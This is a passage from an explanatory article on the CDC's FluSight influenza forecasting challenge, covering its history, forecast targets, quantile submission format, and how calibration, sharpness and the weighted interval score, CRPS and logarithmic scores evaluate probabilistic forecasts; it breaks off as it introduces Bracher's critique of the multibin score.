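# The FluSight influenza forecasting challenge: testing the calibration and sharpness of probabilistic forecasts

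## What does FluSight ask forecasters to predict?

FluSight is an influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) holds each flu season. From autumn to late spring, teams from universities, companies and government agencies submit weekly forecasts of how much influenza there will be nationally and in each part of the country over the next few weeks. Each forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, not a single number. The CDC scores the forecasts when the real figures arrive. It also combines them into one forecast, the FluSight ensemble, which it uses in its public messages.

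FluSight has produced a very large record of how sure forecasters were before the outcomes were known. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the shared software that FluSight now runs on, reports about 29 million rows of forecasts in an archive covering 2015–2020 and almost 14 million more in the collection that began in 2023. That is enough data to check whether outcomes fall inside the forecasters' ranges as often as they should, and how narrow those ranges are. Both checks matter because a wider range is more likely to contain the outcome but less useful to a hospital.

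### How the challenge began

FluSight began with the "Predict the Influenza Season Challenge", a contest that the CDC's Influenza Division ran in the 2013–14 season. Eleven teams entered (Biggerstaff, Johansson and colleagues, *Results from the second year of a collaborative effort to forecast influenza*, 2018). They had to predict the season's timing, peak and intensity using the CDC's routine surveillance and social media data, such as Twitter posts and internet searches. The contest showed that there was no standard way to measure accuracy or express uncertainty, so the CDC and the teams agreed on the targets and scoring before the 2014–15 season began. Five teams took part that season, with seven models. By 2025–26 there were 34 teams and 53 models (CDC, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, 2026).

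The CDC has held the challenge every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. There was too little flu that winter to produce stable forecasts, as the CDC's *About Flu Forecasting* explains. (Kerr and colleagues put the gap a year later, in 2021–22. That is a slip, since 26 teams submitted forecasts in 2021–22.)

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) separates the seasons before the missing 2020–21 season from those after it. It uses a different score for each group because what the teams were predicting had changed.

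### Doctor visits, up to 2019–20

In the first era, the main target was influenza-like illness (ILI), measured as the share of outpatient visits for flu-like symptoms. The data came from ILINet, a network of clinics and practices. By 2019 it had more than 3,500 enrolled providers, of which about 2,200 reported in a given week (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019, *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*). ILI is an indirect measure of influenza because other viruses cause the same symptoms, but the series goes back to 1997–98, so modellers had many past seasons to learn from.

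Teams forecast ILI for the nation and for ten multi-state regions, which makes 11 places. From 2014–15 there were seven targets for each place. Four were short-term, the ILI percentage at one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The other three described the season as a whole:

- Onset: the first week in which ILI reaches a baseline level and then stays there for at least two more weeks. The CDC computes the baseline as the average ILI percentage in non-influenza weeks over the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations.
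- Peak week: the week with the highest ILI percentage.
- Peak intensity: that highest percentage.

In 2014–15 the national baseline was 2.0%. Onset came in the week ending 22 November and the peak in the week ending 27 December, at 5.99%.

FluSight counted weeks ahead from the last week with available data. Because reporting took time, a team forecasting in week 52 had data only up to week 50, so its one-week-ahead forecast was for week 51, which had already ended. Its two-week-ahead forecast was for the current week, and only its three- and four-week-ahead forecasts were for future weeks. Forecasters call an estimate of the present a nowcast and an estimate of the recent past a hindcast.

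Teams assigned probabilities to bins. For peak week, each bin was a week, and a team might put 0.1 on week 1, 0.7 on week 2 and 0.2 on week 3. For ILI percentages, the 2014–15 rules set ten bins, each one percentage point wide, and an eleventh for everything from 10% up. These bins were coarse for a season in which ILI ranged from about 2% to 6%. In later seasons the bins were a tenth of a percentage point wide, as Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) describe in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*. The CDC scored a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the team had assigned to what happened.

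From 2017–18 the CDC also ran pilots for individual states and for national hospitalisation rates.

### Hospital admissions, from 2021–22

ILI became hard to interpret during the COVID-19 pandemic because people changed when they went to the doctor and COVID-19 itself caused flu-like symptoms. The pandemic had also led the government to build a new system for hospital reporting. FluSight switched to it in 2021–22, and the main target became the number of patients admitted to hospitals each week with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's data as the first to cover these admissions systematically in all 50 states.

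The new target, flu admissions, is closer to what a health service has to plan for. It is also a count for each state, whereas the old target was mainly a percentage for each region. But modellers had almost no past seasons of the new data to learn from when deciding how uncertain their forecasts should be, because reporting flu admissions became mandatory only on 2 February 2022, in the middle of the first season.

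Teams also now submit 23 quantiles instead of assigning probabilities to bins. A quantile is the value below which a team expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability. The levels are 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975, and 0.99. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other 22 form 11 central prediction intervals, which are ranges that leave out equal probability on each side. For example, the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles bound the 50% interval, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles bound the 95% interval. The widest is the 98% interval, bounded by the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles.

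A forecast's horizon is how many weeks ahead the predicted week lies. In the first two hospital seasons, horizons ran from 1 to 4. Since 2023–24 they have run from 0, the current week, to 3, with an optional −1 for the week just past. This mostly renumbered the same weeks, because the old horizon of 1 was already the current week. For example, a one-week-ahead forecast submitted on Monday 21 February 2022 was for the week ending that Saturday.

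In October 2025, FluSight began to accept forecasts of its newest target, the proportion of emergency department visits that end in a diagnosis of influenza. Teams submit these forecasts as quantiles too, with values between 0 and 1. The CDC wants this second target partly so that it can switch its public forecasts to it if the hospital data become unavailable or the admission forecasts perform poorly. Only seven groups were contributing at the end of May 2026, according to the CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026). Their combined forecast put the national figure between 0% and 0.5% for the week ending 13 June, compared with 0.2% in the latest data.

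Teams can also submit optional forecasts of the peak week, the peak number of admissions, and the probability of each of five trends, from "large decrease" to "large increase".

### One week's submission

Under the rules in *FluSight 2025-2026*, the CDC's guide to that season's challenge, a team taking part in the week before Christmas 2025 had to submit its file by 11 pm Eastern Time on Wednesday 17 December. The CDC releases new admission data on Wednesdays, so by then the team could have the count for the week ending 13 December. Its forecasts would cover the next four weeks, ending on 20 December, 27 December, 3 January and 10 January. National admissions peaked in the week ending 27 December, so the team would have been forecasting the peak from one week away, without knowing that it was the peak.

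A full submission covers 53 places: the nation, the 50 states, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico. The size of the file follows:

53 places × 4 horizons × 23 quantiles = 4,876 numbers

These make up 212 probability distributions. A team that does this for 30 weeks, the length of the period that Mathis and colleagues evaluated for 2022–23, submits about 146,000 numbers. The optional hindcast adds another 1,219 a week. It doesn't count towards the season's evaluation, because the true figure comes out on deadline day, but the CDC encourages teams to send it to help spot calibration problems. Teams may also leave out places or horizons.

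Each number has its own row, labelled with the place, week and quantile level. Kerr and colleagues print some sample rows from the FluSight baseline, a simple reference model that carries forward the last reported value, for Massachusetts in the week ending 19 November 2022. The row for level 0.25 has the value 45, meaning the model assigned a 25% probability to 45 admissions or fewer. The median forecast was 51 admissions, and hospitals reported 79.

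Nobody can tell from one outcome whether that was a bad forecast. A good forecaster's median is too low half the time, and a surprise in one state in one week may just be an outcome to which the forecaster gave a small probability. To judge the probabilities, one has to collect many forecasts.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

In an invented example, a team's forecast for one state and one week has a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval from 85 to 120, and a 95% interval from 60 to 170. The team makes 40 such forecasts over a season, with different numbers each time. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals of a given level. About 38 of the 40 outcomes should fall inside the 95% intervals and about 20 inside the 50% intervals. If only 30 fall inside the 95% intervals, coverage at that level is 75%, and the team was overconfident.

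Calibration, more broadly, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about a fifth of them. Lutz and colleagues describe how FluSight checked this when forecasts were binned, by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities (such as 10% to 20%) and counting how often they came true.

Coverage at one level can look right while calibration is poor. All the misses might be on the high side, say, or the 95% intervals might be fine and the 50% intervals much too narrow. The probability integral transform (PIT) catches such faults. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that came true:

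PIT = F(y)

Here F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of y or less. If the invented state reports 120 admissions, which was the 0.75 quantile, the PIT is 0.75. If it reports 60, the PIT is 0.025. (With only 23 quantiles to go on, an outcome that falls between two of them fixes the PIT only to within that gap.)

For a calibrated forecaster, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the outcome is a random draw from the forecast distribution, the PIT is below 0.3 exactly when the outcome is below the 0.3 quantile, which happens 30% of the time, and the same holds for any other level. One can therefore check calibration by plotting a histogram of the PIT values and seeing whether it is flat. If the forecast intervals are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails and the PIT values pile up near 0 and 1. If the intervals are too wide, the histogram has a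 hump in the middle. If the forecaster keeps guessing too low, the values pile up near 1.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, and it is usually measured by interval width. In the invented forecast, the 95% interval is 110 admissions wide. Another forecast with a 95% interval from 80 to 130 would be sharper, at 50 wide. Sharpness can be calculated on the day of the forecast because it doesn't depend on the outcome, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Widths are comparable only between forecasts of the same thing, since an interval for California will be wider than one for Vermont whoever makes it.

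On 11 November 2026, for example, the FluSight ensemble predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 national flu hospital admissions for the week ending 28 November, according to the CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). The top of that range is about four times the bottom.

### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster could ignore current data and submit the same forecast every week, in October, at the Christmas peak and in May, using the long-run distribution of a state's weekly admissions over many years. As long as future seasons resembled past ones, 95% of outcomes would fall inside the 95% interval and the PIT histogram would be flat. The forecasts would be calibrated but contain no information specific to the week being predicted.

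Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set this out in a small mathematical model. Each week has a number μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). This number represents everything that anyone could know about the coming week. The outcome is a draw from N(μ, 1). An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues N(μ, 1). The long-run forecaster, which they call climatological because they had the weather in mind, ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every time. The variance is 2 because the variance of μ and the variance around μ are each 1, and they add up.

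The ideal forecaster and the long-run forecaster both have flat PIT histograms and 95% intervals that contain the outcome 95% of the time. But the ideal forecaster's interval is 3.9 units wide, while the long-run forecaster's is 5.5, about 41% wider. The long-run forecaster's coverage is also right only on average. Its fixed interval contains the outcome more than 99% of the time in weeks when μ is 0, but only about 78% of the time when μ is 2, so its misses are concentrated in the unusual weeks, when a hospital would most want a warning.

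A similar forecaster has appeared in FluSight. For the 2014–15 season, Biggerstaff and colleagues built a comparison forecast from past ILI values for the same calendar week. It accounts for January usually being worse than October but uses no information about the current season.

An ideal forecaster must have a flat PIT histogram, but many others can have one too. Gneiting and his co-authors also simulate a forecaster, first devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who sees μ but distorts each forecast at random, shifting it up or down by half a unit or widening it. Every forecast is wrong, yet the errors cancel so closely that the cumulative distribution of the PIT values is never more than about 0.003 away from that of a uniform distribution.

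One principle for judging probabilistic forecasts is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasters whose probabilities match how often events occur, the best forecaster under this principle is the one with the most concentrated distributions. Calibration comes first because sharpness alone is trivial to achieve. A team could enter the same number for all 23 quantiles, but the resulting zero-width intervals would nearly always miss the observed value.

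Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to being the ideal forecaster, but they leave open how strict a notion of calibration this requires. An even spread of PIT values is not strict enough by itself, since it doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's distributions are at least as spread out as the ideal ones. The principle is still clear enough as a practical aim. For FluSight, Mathis and colleagues write that a 95% interval should be just wide enough to capture 95% of the values that hospitals eventually report. To rank its models, though, the CDC needs one number that accounts for both interval width and misses, and since the move to hospital admissions it has used the weighted interval score (WIS).

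## How does the weighted interval score weigh narrow intervals against missed outcomes?

The WIS adds together penalties for the width of a forecast's intervals and for each interval that misses the outcome. Lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the forecast, so a WIS for hospital admissions is a number of admissions.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, 2021) set out the version of the score that FluSight uses. They wrote it for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospitalisations using the same 23 quantiles as FluSight. Use of the score has since spread. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the "de facto standard", and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals and weights.

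### Scoring one interval

The building block is the interval score, which grades a single central prediction interval. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval, and let α be the probability that it leaves out, so that α = 0.05 for a 95% interval. Let d be the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, with d = 0 if the outcome falls inside. The interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

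The invented forecast in the previous section had a 95% interval from 60 to 170 admissions. If hospitals report 120, the score is just the width, 110. If they report 180, the interval misses by 10 and the score is 110 + 40 × 10 = 510.

The multiplier 2/α is 40 for a 95% interval but only 4 for a 50% interval, because a 50% interval is expected to miss half the time. The penalty also grows with the outcome's distance from the interval. Outcomes of 171 and 400 count equally as misses when calculating coverage, but here their penalties are 40 and 9,200.

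### Why honest quantiles give the best expected score

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper, which can be shown by differentiating its expected value, so forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting intervals narrower or wider than their beliefs imply.

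Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome y has a distribution with density f. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score of the interval from l to u is

E(IS) = (u − l) + (2/α) × E[(l − y)₊] + (2/α) × E[(y − u)₊]

Raising u by a small amount shortens the miss by that amount whenever y is above u, and changes nothing otherwise. The derivative of E[(y − u)₊] with respect to u is therefore −P(y > u). Similarly, the derivative of E[(l − y)₊] with respect to l is P(y < l). This gives

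∂E(IS)/∂u = 1 − (2/α) × P(y > u)

∂E(IS)/∂l = −1 + (2/α) × P(y < l)

Both derivatives are zero when P(y > u) = α/2 and P(y < l) = α/2, which makes l and u the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. The second derivatives are (2/α) × f(u) and (2/α) × f(l), which are never negative, so this point is a minimum. (Admissions are whole numbers and have no density, but the expected score is still convex and the quantiles still minimise it.)

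Raising the upper end of a 95% interval by one admission always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but it subtracts 40 from the penalty for a miss if the outcome is higher still. The change lowers the expected total penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 40, so the best upper end is the point where that chance falls to 2.5%.

In *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026) show this trade-off by plotting a forecaster's average miss distance against average interval width as the intervals go from narrow to wide. For the true distribution, the curve has a slope of −α/2 at the interval that leaves out probability α. Widening the 95% interval by one admission therefore reduces the average miss distance by 1/40 of an admission. The interval score multiplies miss distance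 by 40, so this reduction offsets the added width.

### Combining 11 intervals

The WIS takes the interval scores of all K intervals, adds the absolute error of the median m, and forms a weighted average:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

FluSight has K = 11, so the divisor is 11.5. These are the intervals, with the two numbers that govern each:

| Interval | α | Penalty per unit of miss in the interval score (2/α) | Weight in the WIS (α/2) |
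|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 6.7 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.45 |

The last two columns multiply to 1 in every row. The heavy penalties on the wide intervals therefore disappear once the weights come in, and the formula simplifies to

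WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × widthₖ + Σ dₖ] / 11.5

Missing the 98% interval by ten admissions adds as much to the weighted interval score (WIS) as missing the 10% interval by ten. The penalty for width, however, depends on the interval's level. Widening the 98% interval by 100 admissions adds only about 0.09 to the WIS, while widening the 10% interval by the same amount adds about 3.9. The small penalty for wide outer intervals is appropriate because they are rarely of any use.

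An outcome beyond the 98% interval is outside all 11 intervals, so each admission further out adds (½ + 11)/11.5 = 1 to the WIS. Inside the 10% interval, each admission away from the median adds only about 0.04. If a team enters the same number for all 23 quantiles, every interval has zero width and the WIS equals the absolute error of that number, so probabilistic forecasts can be compared directly with single-number forecasts.

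The WIS is proper because the true quantiles minimise the expected score for each interval, and the true median minimises the expected absolute error. Bracher and colleagues note that any non-negative weights give a proper score. They chose these weights for another reason, explained below.

### Two forecasts and two outcomes

An example with K = 2 shows how the terms trade off. Both forecasts have a median of 100 admissions. Forecast A has a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 95% interval from 50 to 220. Forecast B is sharper, with a 50% interval from 90 to 115 and a 95% interval from 70 to 150. The weights are 0.25 for the 50% interval and 0.025 for the 95% interval, and the divisor is 2.5.

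| | A, if 105 | B, if 105 | A, if 240 | B, if 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median's error | 2.5 | 2.5 | 70 | 70 |
| Weighted widths | 16.75 | 8.25 | 16.75 | 8.25 |
| Miss distance, 50% interval | 0 | 0 | 110 | 125 |
| Miss distance, 95% interval | 0 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Sum | 19.25 | 10.75 | 216.75 | 293.25 |
| WIS | 7.7 | 4.3 | 86.7 | 117.3 |

If hospitals report 105 admissions, all the intervals contain the outcome, and B has the better WIS because its intervals are narrower. If they report 240, all the intervals miss. The two forecasts then have the same coverage, but A has the better WIS because the upper ends of its intervals are closer to 240.

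B scores better than A for any outcome between 81.5 and 123.5, and worse outside that range. B's advantage is never more than 3.4, whereas A's reaches 30.6 once the outcome is 220 or more. B therefore needs at least nine weeks of better scores to make up for one such outcome. Whether B's narrow intervals score better overall depends on how often such outcomes occur, which can't be determined from one week's scores.

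### The same score as an average over quantiles

There is another way to write the WIS that makes no mention of intervals. For a quantile q at level τ, the quantile score is

QS = 2 × (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y ≤ q

QS = 2 × τ × (y − q) if y > q

At τ = 0.95, each admission above the quantile adds 1.9 to the penalty, and each admission below it adds 0.1. This 19 to 1 ratio matches the forecast's stated odds that the outcome will fall below the quantile.

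The two quantile scores at the ends of an interval add up to α times its interval score. Substituting this into the definition cancels the weights again, so the WIS is the plain average of the 23 quantile scores. In the example above, forecast A's five quantiles were 50, 80, 100, 130 and 220. With 240 admissions, their quantile scores are 9.5, 80, 140, 165 and 39, which average 86.7, as before.

This form leads to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for forecasts that specify a whole distribution. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less, then

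CRPS = ∫ {F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)}² dx

The term 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise. This is the cumulative distribution function of a forecast that puts all its probability on the outcome. The CRPS integrates the squared difference between this function and that of the submitted forecast over all x.

The CRPS is also the average of the quantile scores over all levels from 0 to 1. The quantile score at level τ multiplies the distance between the quantile q and the outcome y by 2(1 − τ) if q is above y and by 2τ if q is below it. A point x above y lies between y and the quantiles whose levels exceed F(x), and integrating 2(1 − τ) over those levels gives {1 − F(x)}². A point x below y lies between y and the quantiles with levels up to F(x), and integrating 2τ over those levels gives F(x)². These are the squared gaps that the CRPS adds up on either side of the outcome.

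The WIS approximates the CRPS using 23 quantile levels instead of a continuous range, which is why Bracher and colleagues chose weights of α/2. The match is not exact, and the extra levels at 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 give the tails somewhat more weight. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the forecast is that same distribution, the expected CRPS is about 0.564 and the expected WIS about 0.503. The difference hardly matters for comparing models. When Bracher and colleagues converted the forecasts of 26 models from FluSight's 2016–17 season into quantiles, the models' average WIS and average CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

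### Splitting the score into width and penalties

The WIS splits into width terms and penalty terms (including the median's error), which helps show why one forecast beat another. The penalties split further into those for outcomes above the intervals and those for outcomes below. Bracher and colleagues describe the width terms as representing sharpness and the penalty terms as representing calibration.

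Two models' one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in 2016–17 illustrate the split between interval width and penalties for missed outcomes. KCDE used kernel conditional density estimation, which builds a distribution from similar past situations, and SARIMA was a standard seasonal time-series model. Their intervals were about equally wide on average, but SARIMA had larger penalties, so its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for KCDE.

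Judging by coverage, SARIMA appeared better calibrated than KCDE, despite its larger penalties. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of the season's outcomes, while KCDE's contained all of them.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast incurs penalties. Suppose the truth follows a standard normal distribution and the forecast matches it exactly. The 80% interval runs from −1.28 to 1.28, a width of 2.56. The outcome falls outside it a fifth of the time, as it should, and the average miss distance is 0.095, counting outcomes inside the interval as zero. At 10 per unit, the expected penalty is 0.95. The expected interval score is therefore 3.51, and penalties make up about 27% of it.

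For this perfect forecast, penalties make up about 16% of the expected score for the 95% interval and 47% for the 50% interval. In the full WIS with FluSight's 11 intervals, they make up about 58%. A chart that split this score into width and penalties would show penalties as the larger part, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was overconfident.

The penalties measure how far outcomes fell outside the intervals. That distance depends both on how predictable the season was and on whether the stated probabilities were right. A forecaster who could halve the uncertainty and stay calibrated would halve both the interval widths and the penalties.

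### Separating miscalibration from ignorance

Another way to split the score isolates calibration, but it needs a stricter notion of calibration than coverage. In *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles*, Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) distinguish unconditional calibration, the usual coverage check, from conditional calibration. In its strictest form, conditional calibration requires the probabilities to be right across all the occasions when the forecaster issued the same forecast. For example, across all the weeks in which a team's 95% interval ran from 60 to 170, 2.5% of the outcomes should be below 60 and 2.5% above 170.

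The split compares the forecaster's average score with the scores of two substitutes. The reference forecast is the long-run distribution of outcomes, the same every time. The recalibrated forecast replaces each forecast with the distribution of the outcomes that actually followed it. Then

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

- Uncertainty is the score of the reference forecast. It depends only on the outcomes.
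- Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the reference. It measures the useful information in the forecasts, whether or not their probabilities were right.
- Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecast scores than its recalibrated version.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) develops this split for a broad class of scores, including those for quantiles. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) work it out for the CRPS in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, and Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) do so for the interval score in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*.

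The mathematical model in the previous section makes a convenient test. Its ideal forecaster knows μ, the centre of each week's distribution, and states the right standard deviation of 1, while its long-run forecaster ignores μ. Add an overconfident forecaster who also sees μ but states a standard deviation of 0.7. Their expected CRPS splits as follows:

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | CRPS |
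|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Ideal | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.564 |
| Overconfident | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.015 | 0.579 |

In this split, the whole difference between the long-run and ideal forecasters comes from information. The overconfident forecaster has the same information as the ideal one, and bad calibration worsens its score by only 0.015. Knowing μ improves the score about 16 times as much as stating the uncertainty correctly.

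The miscalibration term can also detect faults that coverage misses. Allen and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes from the same model and scored several forecasters' 90% intervals. The unfocused forecaster averages the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down by one unit at random. Its intervals covered 89% of outcomes, compared with 88% for the ideal forecaster, so both would pass a coverage check. But the unfocused forecaster's forecasts are not conditionally calibrated, and its average interval score was 4.56, worse than the ideal forecaster's 4.23.

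The recalibrated forecast is hard to estimate because a team rarely issues exactly the same forecast twice, so each forecast has only one outcome. Allen and colleagues handle this by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes and fitting the best set of distributions that respects that order. They advise using at least 500 forecasts, or more if many of the intervals are nested, because nested intervals cannot be ranked as higher or lower. A FluSight team makes about 30 forecasts a season for one state at one horizon. Pooling the states gives enough forecasts, but then a team would get credit for discrimination just for knowing that California has more admissions than Vermont.

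### The low price of overconfidence

The overconfident forecaster's small loss is not a quirk of that example. Suppose the truth is normal with standard deviation 1, and a forecaster centres the distribution correctly but gives it standard deviation s. The CRPS equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. For normal distributions these distances have simple formulas, and the expected score comes out as

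E(CRPS) = {√(2(1 + s²)) − s} / √π

The honest value s = 1 minimises this. The table shows what other values cost.

| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval | Expected CRPS compared with the honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69% | 99.7% | 5.0% worse |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | – |
| 0.9 | 46% | 92% | 0.3% worse |
| 0.7 | 36% | 83% | 2.6% worse |
| 0.5 | 26% | 67% | 8.1% worse |
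| 0 (a single number) | 0% | 0% | 41% worse |

A forecaster whose 95% intervals miss 17% of the time, more than three times as often as they should, has an expected score only 2.6% worse than that of a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the forecast's standard deviation is half the calibrated value, a third of outcomes fall outside the 95% interval, but the expected score is still only about 8% worse.

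Part of the reason is that any smooth function is flat near its minimum. For small errors the relative loss is about (s − 1)²/4, which is only about 0.25% when the standard deviation is misstated by 10%. The overconfident forecaster's intervals are also the right intervals with the wrong labels. With s = 0.7, the interval labelled 95% is really the 83% interval. Milanesi and colleagues prove more generally that a symmetric forecast with the right median has the same trade-off curve between width and miss distance as a symmetric truth, and only the labels along the curve differ.

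FluSight's extra tail levels make the WIS only slightly stricter than the CRPS. With the 23 FluSight levels, the expected losses are about 3.3% for s = 0.7 and 10.5% for s = 0.5. For s = 0.7, the width part of the WIS falls from 0.213 to 0.149 while the penalties rise from 0.290 to 0.371, so the decrease in width offsets most of the increase in penalties.

The 95% interval alone is far more sensitive. Its expected interval score is 25% worse when s = 0.7 and 90% worse when s = 0.5. But its weight is small, so it contributes only about 2% of an honest forecaster's expected WIS. The 50% interval contributes about 11%, and its score is only 2% worse when s = 0.7. The WIS averages a large loss in the tails with small losses elsewhere, which have most of the weight.

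Errors in the centre of the forecast worsen the score more than errors in its spread. Placing the whole distribution 0.23 standard deviations too high or too low, with the right standard deviation, worsens the score by the same 2.6%. If the standard deviation for a state is 100 admissions, a median that is off by 23 worsens the score as much as understating the standard deviation by 30%, and a median that is off by 40 worsens it as much as understating the standard deviation by half. A team with slightly better medians can therefore score better than a better-calibrated rival. Bracher and colleagues noticed two such models in the 2016–17 season, which had fairly accurate centres, tails that were too light and comparatively good interval-based scores.

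A 2.6% penalty may be appropriate if all outcomes matter in proportion to their distance from the forecast. It is harder to justify for a hospital that sets its capacity at the top of the 95% interval. Admissions would exceed that capacity in one week in 40 with a calibrated forecast, but in about one week in 12 with s = 0.7.

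## Why did FluSight abandon its earlier scoring rules?

The rule that the CDC used before the WIS was much harder on overconfident forecasts, at least in its plain form. According to Lutz and colleagues, the CDC judged the 2013–14 entries only qualitatively. Since then it has used three rules, one of them twice:

| Seasons | Scoring rule | What earned credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Logarithmic score | Probability in the correct bin |
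| 2015–16 to 2018–19 | Multibin logarithmic score | Probability in the correct bin and its neighbours |
| 2019–20 | Logarithmic score | Probability in the correct bin |
| From 2021–22 | WIS | 23 quantiles close to the outcome |

The CDC dropped the multibin score after a statistician showed that it rewarded forecasters for claiming more certainty than they had. The later move to the weighted interval score (WIS) had more to do with the format of the forecasts.

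### The logarithmic score and its floor

If a forecast gave probability p to the bin that contained the outcome, then

logarithmic score = ln(p)

The best possible score is 0, which a team gets by assigning a probability of 1 to the correct bin. A probability of 0.6 scores −0.51, and a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes that bin i has probability qᵢ and reports pᵢ, the expected score is Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ). Given that the reported probabilities must add up to 1, this sum is largest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ.

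A team that gave zero probability to what happened would score minus infinity, and its average would stay there however well it did later. The CDC therefore set a minimum score of −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. As Biggerstaff and colleagues explain, missing forecasts also scored −10, as did forecasts whose probabilities added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1. The CDC then averaged each team's scores and took the exponential to get its "skill", a number between 0 and 1 equal to the geometric mean of the probabilities the team gave to what happened.

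A single score of −10 still lowers a team's skill a lot. A team that scores −0.5 every week for 20 weeks has a skill of 0.61. If it scores −10 in one of those weeks instead, its average score drops to −0.975 and its skill to 0.38.

Strictly speaking, the floor makes the score improper. Forecasters can raise their expected score by entering zero for any bin they consider less likely than about 1 in 8,100, because they can move that probability to other bins and can't score below −10. But the gain hardly matters, because it is less than 0.01 even with 131 bins.

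### Credit for near misses

ILI figures change after publication as late reports come in from clinics. A small revision can move the outcome into the next bin and turn a good score into a bad one. To reduce this effect, the CDC began in 2015–16 to also count the probability a forecast gave to the bins on either side of the correct one (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*).

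CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, a guide to the scoring, gives the example of a team that puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on the season starting in weeks 44, 45 and 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores ln(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = ln(0.6) = −0.51, whereas the plain score would be ln(0.3) = −1.20.

With d bins counted on each side of the correct bin i, the general formula is

multibin score = ln(pᵢ₋d + … + pᵢ + … + pᵢ₊d)

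For onset and peak week, d, the number of bins on each side of the correct one that also earned credit, was 1. It was also 1 for ILI percentages in 2015–16, when the bins were half a percentage point wide, so the window that earned credit was 1.5 points wide. That equaled the gap between the season's national baseline, 2.1%, and its peak, 3.6%. The CDC later cut the bins to a tenth of a point and set d to 5, which made the window 1.1 points wide. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, a 2022 survey, notes that the effects of the choice of tolerance are unclear.

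### How the multibin score rewarded false sharpness

Johannes Bracher criticised the multibin score in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) gives the full argument.

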